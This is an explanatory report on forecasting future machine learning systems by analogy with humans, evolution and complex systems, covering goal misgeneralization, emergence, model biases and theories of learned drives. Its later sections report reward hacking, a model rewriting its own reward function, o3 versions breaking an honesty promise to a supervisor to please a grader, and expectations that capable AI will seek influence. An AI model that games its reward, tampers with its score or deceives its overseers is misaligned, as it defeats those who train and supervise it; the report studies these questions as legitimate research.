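# Humans, evolution and complex systems as reference classes for future machine learning systems

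## Why look beyond current models and ideal agents

Most forecasts of how future machine learning systems will behave use one of two methods. Some forecasters measure current models and extend the trends. Others imagine an ideal optimizer, an agent that perfectly maximizes a fixed objective, and work out what it would do.

Forecasters can also start from existing things that learn, adapt or evolve: humans, species under natural selection, and complex systems such as economies and ecosystems. Each is a reference class, meaning a set of known cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to future machine learning systems to base predictions on. Whether they are similar enough depends a great deal on how machine learning systems acquire their behavior, so the report discusses training first.

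### Training and learned goals

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the model outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers set the weights. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. For text, the task is usually to predict what comes next. A method called gradient descent compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. Weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips produce a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for a particular task.

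Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a narrower dataset, such as a large set of radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs receive a score, called a reward, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. The scores may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as running code the model wrote.

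Nobody writes a goal into the network during this process. If the trained system reliably steers toward some outcome, that outcome is its learned goal, which may differ from what the developers scored. Training tests behavior only in the situations it includes, so two goals that lead to the same actions in all of those situations earn the same score.

In reward hacking, a flawed score lets a system score highly in a way its designers did not intend. But a system can also learn the wrong goal when the score is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) studies agents that kept their abilities in a new setting but used them for the wrong end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) also discusses one of these agents, which was rewarded for opening boxes with keys. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so picking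 up every key was always useful. When the experimenters made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Collecting keys was a proxy, meaning that it went along with the training target during training. It stopped doing so because of a distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped the system and those it later met.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) report a starker case, in which an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and earned a large negative score, although it could observe its past reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent did worse by competently pursuing the wrong goal than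 it would have done by acting incompetently. Ngo and colleagues point out that greater ability may even make such failures worse, because a better model of the world helps an agent that plans with a biased estimate of reward to reach the wrong goal more efficiently.

These are small artificial worlds with large shifts between training and test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that they are weak evidence about realistic settings, where a wrong goal may often just make a system fail. It also notes that behavior alone cannot show which goal, if any, a system has learned. The key-gathering agent might have had something like a desire for keys, or only a habit of moving toward key-shaped pixels. "Learned goal" describes what a system's behavior tends toward, and "misalignment" (a system pursuing something its developers did not intend) is imprecise in the same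 way.

### Steinhardt's case for more anchors

A forecaster who knows the reward, then, still can't tell what goal training will produce. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in early 2022 that observing current models only partly helps. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, starts from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how a change in quantity can bring a change in kind. Steinhardt calls such changes emergence and finds four in the history of machine learning.

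Cheap storage made learning from data practical. The idea of statistical translation dates from 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988, in a decade when the price of a gigabyte fell from over $100,000 to about $9,000. Faster hardware then let deep networks overtake simpler methods that had beaten them at small scale. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them explicitly for that. On one translation test, a version of GPT-3 with 100 million weights scored 5, and one with 400 million scored 25. Power and colleagues identified "grokking" in 2021. After 1,000 training steps, their networks had perfect accuracy on the training examples and almost none on new ones. Accuracy on new examples suddenly rose after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

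Steinhardt dates these shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that trends are breaking more and more often. This pattern is itself a trend, which makes it awkward to forecast by extending the others.

Steinhardt concedes in *Appendix: More Is Different in Other Domains* that four hand-picked cases are not many, and looks to other sciences for a starting estimate of how common emergence is. For example, a few ants wander about and starve, while a large number form a self-sustaining colony. Hemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently because of a property that small molecules cannot have. Steinhardt found emergence common across the sciences and most common in biology, and this moved his view about as much as the four cases did. But the survey is also selective, because anyone who looks for examples of emergence will find them and overlook the cases where something grew larger without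 changing in a surprising way.

A more technical objection is that sudden jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, recounts it. Suppose an answer has ten parts and the metric gives credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each part right climbs steadily from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of full marks goes from about 0.1 percent to about 35 percent, so smooth improvement can look like a sudden jump.

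This seriously weakens claims of sharp transitions. It weakens Steinhardt's argument less, because that argument allows for gradual emergence and requires only that forecasters fail to see a change coming, which they often do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, at least under current practice, performance on particular tasks more often than not has no predictable relation to scale, and that a relation found in one experimental setup may disappear in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an analysis in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably, and reports that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but does not remove it. Models also no longer improve only by getting larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation while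 a model is in use.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that most papers on language models use "emergence" for any discontinuous gain, whereas complexity scientists mean a reorganization that allows a new and often simpler description of the whole, one that can leave out the microscopic details. Here the word means only behavior of a whole that cannot easily be predicted from its parts or from a smaller version.

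The obvious alternative to current models as a guide to future systems is the ideal optimizer of philosophical thought experiments. The best-known such thought experiment is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories because someone asked it for paperclips. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) counts the ideal optimizer as one of three reference classes, or "anchors", alongside current systems and human abilities that current systems lack. Steinhardt values this anchor because its predictions differ so much from those of the other two, but he objects that it leaves out most of what researchers know about actual networks. Networks often generalize in ways that people find natural, researchers can look inside them, and they change smoothly during training. Ignoring all this leaves predictions with too few constraints and,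 in Steinhardt's view, makes them too pessimistic.

Thought experiments can also start from something closer to real systems. Steinhardt considers an agent that comes to do most of its learning as it works, from what it reads and tries, while its weights stay fixed. Its behavior would then depend less on gradient descent and more on whatever drives it already had. The change could be sudden, because this kind of learning is faster than gradient descent.

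The essay then names other anchors but leaves them mostly undeveloped. Non-human animals would widen the reference class beyond humans. Evolution and the economy are both powerful optimization processes with no central planner. Steinhardt is most enthusiastic about complex systems, which include brains, organizations, economies and ecosystems, and so cover most of the other anchors. In the rough weights he later published, complex systems count ten times as much as humans, partly because humanity is a single data point while complex systems supply many. He also suspects that people already rely on human comparisons without noticing, and so need no encouragement to use them.

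One reader of the essay replied that this has it backwards, because a general artificial intelligence is by definition a thing that thinks, and humans are almost the only things that think. One side counts cases and the other points to a resemblance, but neither has yet explained why these should bear on the prediction.

### When a comparison supports a prediction

In the usual form of an analogical argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source resembles a target in certain known ways and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Many poor arguments fit this form. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might well hold life because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but Reid did not show that any of them makes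 Earth habitable.

In 1966, Mary Hesse distinguished the resemblances between two cases from the causal connections within each. On her account, a good analogy needs the shared features to be causally connected to the predicted one. It also fails if the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid, an analogy Hesse considered unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

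Both conditions are somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points, but the prediction was still sensible to test. Which properties count as essential also depends on what one is trying to infer. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for this. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the predicted one, and reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The argument fails if a difference between source and target breaks the connection (a critical disanalogy), but other differences do no harm, however many there are.

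A closer match to a known example can even be less likely to share its traits. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing and resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because cold makes life less likely in both places.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad, and holds that an analogy's strength depends entirely on the facts of the particular case. He may be right, but a forecaster would still need to look for much the same facts. It also helps to ask how much an analogy is meant to establish. Some arguments are meant to give a conclusion a definite probability, while many are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation, which is much easier. Steinhardt's examples of ants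 and hemoglobin easily meet this lower standard, but they don't show how often the next model will surprise its makers.

Having many cases in a reference class helps if the same mechanism operates in all of them. With a thousand such complex systems, a forecaster can check which features accompany the outcome. If the systems share little beyond the label, a thousand are no more useful than one. A single case with a well-understood mechanism may be more useful than a thousand of either kind.

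Another problem is that everything belongs to many classes. A life insurer can count deaths among people of a customer's age, weight or medical history, and each count gives a different risk for the same person. This is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, face versions of it too.

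In machine learning, the choice of reference class can settle a question before any evidence comes in. One such question is whether findings about today's networks will hold for much larger ones. A comparison with biology suggests that they often will, since biological findings tend to carry over even where emergence is everywhere. A comparison with economics suggests the opposite, because results from one economy are notoriously hard to transfer to another. Steinhardt prefers biology, arguing that researchers uncover lawlike behavior through fast controlled experiments, which are easy to run on networks and hard to run on economies. He also proposed testing whether a science of machine learning would find robust regularities within five years, a period now nearly over. The results so far are mixed. The laws for individual tasks often fail, but *Small-Scale Experiments* describes one regularity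 that has held up well. A model's prediction error in pretraining corresponds to its capability, even across changes in size and design, as long as the training data stay the same.

Steinhardt's choice can be argued with, because it rests on a stated cause and on a test that could go against it. The same demand applies to humans, evolution and complex systems, and it comes down to four questions:

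1. What mechanism do the known cases share with machine learning systems?
2. What does that mechanism predict about learned goals or failures?
3. Which difference between the cases would block the prediction?
4. What have experiments and real incidents shown so far?

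## Human abilities and human errors as predictors

Human abilities and human errors can both help forecast what future models will do. If people do something well that current models do badly, future models will probably learn to do it. If human judgment goes wrong in consistent ways, models may go wrong in the same ways. Both predictions are about cognition, meaning how a system perceives, learns and reasons. Whether a model's persona could have motives like a person's is a separate question.

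### Abilities that people have and models lack

Steinhardt's 2022 essay on anchors listed abilities that people had and the models of the time lacked: mastery of external tools, such as calculators, search engines and programming; very efficient learning, such as picking up a new subject by reading a textbook once; and long-term planning, such as reaching goals that take months.

Models now use tools well. Google has described how a few dozen AI agents built an operating system for about $900 in fees, supposedly from a single prompt. But the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, so people may have done much of the planning. Models' own planning has improved greatly since 2022. By late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but not yet tasks that would take months.

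Models have made the least progress in learning efficiently. Pretraining still takes far more examples than any student needs. A model can use a textbook in its prompt, but reading it doesn't change the model's weights. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*). Nobody would say the same of the models' tool use, although his remark is one researcher's judgment and is now a year old.

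So the list has done fairly well. The forecast was also hard to prove wrong, because Steinhardt expected these abilities only in models "sufficiently far in the future" and conceded that the method does not show how soon they will arrive. An ability that has not appeared yet therefore does not count against the forecast.

The method also doesn't predict the order in which AI systems will gain abilities. People learn from textbooks long before they do research in mathematics, but AI systems have solved famous open problems while still learning far less efficiently than a student. More generally, according to The Yale Review, one skill often predicts similar skills in people, whereas AI systems can excel at one problem and fail at another much like it.

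A list of human strengths also can't include abilities that no human has. Humans may not even be a good standard for judging the abilities they do have. Stockfish, a chess program, would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. This may be because computers are very good at chess, but the 2025 essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* raises the possibility that even Carlsen is bad at it.

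Biology gives us reasons to suspect that human thought is narrow. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, points out that brains use far more energy for their weight than most other organs. Natural selection should therefore have given humans little more than the abilities that were useful enough on the African savanna to justify that energy use. For example, people can hold only about seven items in working memory, a limit that the simplest computer exceeds. Wolpert also treats humans as one species among billions. Every other species lacks the abilities it would need to understand physical reality fully, so humans probably lack some too. He admits that this statistical argument is crude. Its reference class is also doubtful, because humans differ from all other species in the relevant respect, which is that they do science. The energy argument, for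 its part, doesn't explain why savanna-dwellers could work out particle physics, a puzzle that Wolpert himself raises.

Forecasters can predict non-human abilities more directly by starting from facts about computers. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) predicts superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics by 2030. It also predicts that copies of a model can share what each of them learns, because they have identical weights. No list of human talents would suggest this ability. Steinhardt estimated that the copies could do 2,500 human years' worth of learning in one day. This rate depends on how fast each copy works and how many copies run at once (*How much is 1.8 million years of work?*), neither of which has much to do with human cognition.

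### Errors that people make

Psychologists have cataloged many regular errors in human judgment. In an example from 1979, people imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In a second question, they have received $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500 in the first case and gamble in the second, although both questions offer the same final amounts.

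Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put this and similar questions to twelve models from four companies. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Of six such questions, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, such as judgments of probability, larger and newer models answered less like people and were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human raters' preferences makes a model's choices more human, while more data and computation help it find the statistically right answer. If so, as models improve, human behavior would become a worse predictor of their errors of calculation and a better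 predictor of their preferences. But the study used few questions, and its models date from 2023 and 2024.

In a much larger study, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios and collecting 2.8 million answers. The models' behavior fitted the bias being tested in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of instances. People don't show every bias every time either, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether models are more or less biased than humans.

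A sharper test is whether the errors have the same cause. Psychologists often attribute human biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. Reasoning models produce a long stretch of text before they answer, and if this works like human deliberation, more of it should mean less bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models with 12,350 queries. Each of 30 management decisions came in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate toward it (anchoring). The bias score was

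s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the irrelevant feature, n is the number of options on the scale, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

Only anchoring produced a human-like shift, and its effect size was very large (d = 1.89, where 0.8 usually counts as large). Four other biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. In framing, people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. A reversed bias is no more rational than a human one, because the answer still depends on something irrelevant.

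Reasoning models did not show less bias than comparable models without reasoning. Their scores for the size of their bias were 0.031 higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. The reasoning models were allowed 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) but used only 118 to 1,617 on average, so much longer reasoning might still help. A one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

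Models might instead make human errors by copying them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. When the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models favored payments in Tenits (d = 0.61), though less so when this cost them more. That could be reasonable, since people might know something about Tenits. But the models also favored Tenits when told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is no evidence that Tenits are better, since anyone would prefer 12 to 11 if the currencies were equally good.

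In another experiment, the models read papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even though the papers described it as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. All these experiments put the human behavior in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about what models learn in pretraining. Still, they show how a model could make a human error without reasoning like a human.

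Copying can also hide an error. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job, which is impossible. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that the model Jev answered the original version of a famous puzzle about this fallacy correctly all 500 times, and an edited version wrongly all 500 times, so a test that used only the original wording would have found no bias. The most likely explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to the puzzle and not the rule behind it.

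Some errors that language models make have no human counterpart. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, both people and models preferred doing nothing to acting, but the models' preference was stronger. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency the people did not show. Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite action could therefore change these models' decisions.

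Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They conclude that earlier findings about the morals of language models do not hold. The same problem could affect bias tests generally, because a model whose answers depend on labels may seem to have or lack a human bias for reasons unrelated to that bias.

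### Adversarial images

Networks that recognize images make errors that look even stranger. In a well-known example, adding noise too faint for people to notice makes a network confidently label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers can also create patterns that look like nonsense to people but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Both are called adversarial images. In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), an expert panel convened by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, described how changing a single pixel could change a network's label from bus to banana. The panel concluded that AI vision is idiosyncratic compared with human vision, which is also easy to trick but in very different ways.

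The comparison is not quite fair, however, because a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't reply that an image is nonsense. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a task closer to the network's by showing them adversarial images with a choice of labels and asking which label a machine had picked. People guessed right more often than chance, even for some images that look like static. When the only alternative was the machine's second choice, 91 percent of participants agreed with its first, according to European Scientist's *Humans can think like computers*. That is a percentage of participants rather than of answers, so agreement on any one image could be much weaker.

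Critics reanalyzed the data and disputed the conclusion. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019) reports that agreement ranges from well below chance to well above it, depending on which images and labels the experimenters choose. For example, the labels could matter if a network labels a pattern of red curves on white as a baseball. Someone choosing between "baseball" and "toaster" could match the network's answer from the red curves alone, without seeing a baseball.

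Zhou and Firestone can fairly conclude that human intuition carries some information about what a network will answer, and that a bizarre error doesn't by itself prove alien perception. But people can guess a network's mistake without making it themselves, and someone who guesses that a machine answered "gibbon" still sees a panda. The critics can fairly conclude that the overlap is patchy, but not that it is absent, because people do agree with the network on some images. The experiment is also limited as a guide to forecasting, because participants guessed the labels of images they were shown, whereas a forecaster would need to know beforehand which images will fool the network.

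### The dispute over anthropomorphism

Steinhardt thinks machine learning researchers are right to distrust anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human. He argues that anthropomorphism is intuitively persuasive but has a mixed record in the field at best. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gives humans a weight of 0.3, compared with 4 for current systems and 2 for thought experiments.

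The reader who objected that AI belongs with humans because it thinks also disputed this record. The reader argued that people who expected AI to resemble the brain were right to back neural networks and to expect that AI would need a long education and have human-like limits. On this view, models should also absorb human concepts and values because they learn from records of human experience.

The success of neural networks supports the comparison with humans. The comparison's other predictions are less impressive. Pretraining is long, like human schooling, but it uses trillions of examples, far more than any school covers. Humans also have short lives and small working memories, and they can share their thoughts only through slow channels such as speech. Models have different limits, so they may not make the errors that human limits cause.

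Training on human output is the best reason to expect models to resemble people, but it supports some predictions much better than others. Models learn much of the same content as people, including errors that people often write down, but they may not process it in the same way. Predictions that depend on shared processing have done poorly so far. Longer reasoning hasn't reliably reduced models' biases, and a model's skill at one task is a weak guide to its skill at a similar one. Post-training also changes a model's biases, so they can't be predicted from the shared content alone. Kraishan cites one study in which human-like biases weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which fine-tuning introduced biases that the base model had lacked.

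Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same training data. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print and internet search, rather than primarily intelligent agents. A human-like error in a model would then resemble a mistake copied from one book into another, from which we can learn something about the first author but nothing about how the copyist thinks. This view fits the copying experiments well. It fits AI agents less well, because they can spend a day writing software, which books and search engines can't do.

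## How human motives are learned, and what that suggests about AI goals

A baby likes warmth and sweetness, dislikes pain and has no concept of money, but decades later the same person may give up holidays to pay off a loan. Simple built-in rewards and a long period of learning have produced a goal that the genome doesn't specify. Reinforcement learning is broadly similar, so the human case might show how the goals of AI systems will relate to their rewards.

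### From innate rewards to adult values

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has worked out this two-level picture in detail. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026) divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genome. It runs reflexes and sends the reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns. Humans and squirrels may have similar learning algorithms, but a human brainstem might reward high social status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

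Innate circuits can detect only crude cues. Mice run when a dark blob, often a bird, expands in their upper visual field. The human brainstem may have a face detector, but it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. No circuit like this could recognize a debt or an admired colleague, so something more is needed to explain why people feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of a colleague they admire.

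Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk uses laughter as an example. An innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as when someone tickles a baby. A predictor receives input from many neurons, keeps the connections that help it predict laughter and weakens the others. As the child learns more abstract concepts, the predictor starts to respond to jokes and awkward moments as well, even though the genome contains nothing about jokes.

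Songbirds provide some evidence for this kind of process. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practices it thousands of times, and dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorized version. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on the audience as well as the memorized song. Brains can therefore compute rewards from learned content, but this doesn't confirm Byrnes's particular mechanism, most of which is untested.

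Each part of the picture has a rough counterpart in AI training:

| In a person | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| The genome specifies innate reward signals | Developers choose a reward function |
| Experience changes the connections between neurons | Gradient descent changes the weights |
| The adult has values, such as staying out of debt | The trained system has a learned goal |

If the comparison holds, a learned goal should be related to the reward but not identical to it, and should depend heavily on which reward is chosen. Byrnes expects that one human-like learning algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 wildly different sets of desires, even if the resulting agents behaved alike for a while.

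Brains and current machine learning systems differ in several ways that weaken the analogy. Reinforcement learning usually combines everything into one score, whereas Byrnes thinks the human steering subsystem may send hundreds or thousands of different signals. Even fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. A brain keeps learning throughout life, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Innate rewards start to act on a child who has hardly any concepts, while a language model has already been trained on text about almost everything, including reward, before reinforcement learning begins.

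### Many innate drives or a few

The two-level picture leaves open how much of human character is innate, but Byrnes thinks a good deal of it is. He thinks any general intelligence probably needs some drives, such as curiosity, at least early in its learning, but he doubts that it needs the social instincts behind guilt, affection and a sense of fairness. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan elaborately and answer questions about honor and justice correctly, but are not motivated by either. An AI could likewise understand ethics well without caring about it. Byrnes argues that AI systems will lack social instincts by default, because developers can build a capable system without them and nobody knows exactly how these instincts work.

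Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks that a few general drives explain most of human motivation. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives the central place to empowerment, roughly the ability to influence the future. Klyubin and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2005. In the version Cannell prefers, *A* is the sequence of actions an agent takes over some period and *S* is the state of the world afterward. Empowerment is

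E = max I(A; S),

where I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two (how much the actions reveal about the outcome), and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain outcome, E is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A prisoner who can bring about only two states has 1 bit of empowerment, and someone who can bring about eight has 3 bits.

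Simple artificial agents that maximize approximations of this quantity move to the center of rooms, use keys and escape from predators, although nobody rewards them for doing so. Cannell explains curiosity, ambition and fun in the same way. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, empathy and love, which evolution had to add separately.

The two men disagree most clearly about social status. In replies included in Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Cannell argues that children learn to seek status because their parents' beliefs have a huge effect on their lives. Children try to influence those beliefs, much as infants learn to control their own limbs. Byrnes responds that infants can't realistically work out which actions will give them more options. He also points out that although a quick temper may protect people by giving them a reputation, they don't lose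 their tempers for that reason. Cannell's theory easily explains why people learn to value money. It less easily explains why some people pursue revenge at the expense of everything else they want, though Cannell accepts that anger is innate.

Byrnes and Cannell also looked to art for evidence. In many countries, people like pictures of landscapes with water and trees. Byrnes suspects an innate response to some simple visual feature, while Cannell thinks people like views that provide information. They debated whether a river still provides information to someone who has looked at it through the same window for three years. Byrnes admits that neither theory makes sharp predictions about which pictures people hang on their walls.

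Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than it first seems. Cannell found it reasonable that fully describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code. Both think that empathy depends on some purpose-built circuitry, and that an AI could be very capable without it. Both also expect capable AI systems to seek influence. Cannell thinks general learning requires such a drive, while Byrnes thinks influence is useful for almost any goal.

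Cannell's and Byrnes's predictions differ mainly about an AI's other goals. If Cannell is right, capable systems with different rewards should still have broadly similar motives and take their long-term values from the human culture they learn from. If Byrnes is right, their goals should vary with the reward, and some rewards would lead to goals no human has ever had. Forecasters could test these predictions by training equally capable agents on the same data with very different rewards.

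Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out that blind people don't seem to care less about others, even though they presumably miss many innate rewards that depend on sight. Human values therefore seem to survive some changes in the reward signals, which is encouraging for anyone who has to choose a reward for an AI. But this evidence doesn't show whether Byrnes or Cannell is right, because voices, touch and smell could trigger the same social instincts.

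Cannell concludes from his theory that if almost all of people's long-term goals benefit from empowerment, an AI could help people by increasing their empowerment, without a detailed model of what they value. Franzmeyer and colleagues have tried this in simple simulated worlds. Their assistant had no information about another agent's reward, but it opened a door for that agent and moved out of its way. With a shorter planning horizon, however, the assistant blocked the agent from entering a tunnel because the agent would have had fewer options inside.

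Byrnes fears the same problem on a larger scale. People want options partly so that they can give some up for things like friendship and fun, and an AI that valued only people's options would want to stop them. Cannell replies that the AI could aim to maximize human empowerment in a particular year, say 2048, and be indifferent to how people use it in 2049. Byrnes accepts that this would avoid the problem, but only if developers could give an AI exactly that goal. The two-level picture suggests that the AI would end up with a related goal instead.

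### Whether trained agents want reward

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained to get reward won't necessarily want reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever it puts away trash. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as those for recognizing trash and moving toward it. The agent may end up wanting a tidy room, or just tending to pick things up, without caring about the reward.

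People seem to develop goals other than reward and then protect them. Children value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Scientists know how to stimulate that system directly, and some neuroscientists could probably arrange it for themselves, but they don't. Their restraint is limited evidence, because brain surgery is dangerous and even someone who wanted pleasure above all might refuse it. Better evidence is that many people avoid heroin precisely because they know how rewarding it is and want to protect the goals they already have.

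Yet addiction is what we would expect from Turner's mechanism. A drug acts on the reward system and so reinforces whatever led the person to take it, until the drug displaces goals the person once cared about more. The refusals suggest that an AI system can know about a source of reward without pursuing it, but addiction suggests that this may not last once the system has tried it. A model that has never tampered with its score may have no inclination to, but if it happens to do so during training and gets a high score, it will become more likely to do it again. On this view, developers should worry most about which exploits a model can find while its weights are still changing.

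Turner's argument has two limits. First, it applies only to training methods that directly strengthen successful behavior. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the highest is aiming at reward much more literally, and people plan somewhat like this at least some of the time. Second, Turner also argued that an agent can't come to want reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. That may be true of children, but language models learn about reward from text beforehand. In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws this argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely.

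Turner still thinks the core claim has held up. Reward hacking is common, as when a model writes code that outputs the expected answers instead of computing them. But it doesn't necessarily reflect a desire for reward itself. When Anthropic gradually encouraged a model to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

A more recent experiment makes the claim look less secure. It is hard to tell whether a model is pursuing what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because the two usually coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's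 leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. If behavior follows the grader in both copies, the model is responding to what it thinks earns reward. They first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

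This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, at least in coding tasks. It doesn't quite refute Turner, who defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. The o3 experiment never offered that choice. But the distinction may not matter much in practice. One reader of Turner's later essay doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, and thinks it wants to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. A model like that could be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that wants reward itself.

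### Characters learned from text

Byrnes's argument is mainly about future systems that learn as brains do, and he doubts that language models will become generally intelligent. If language models do, as many researchers expect, we may learn little about them from the brain's steering subsystem. They can acquire human-like motives by learning to predict text, much of which is about people who want things. Neither Byrnes nor Cannell puts this process at the center of his theory.

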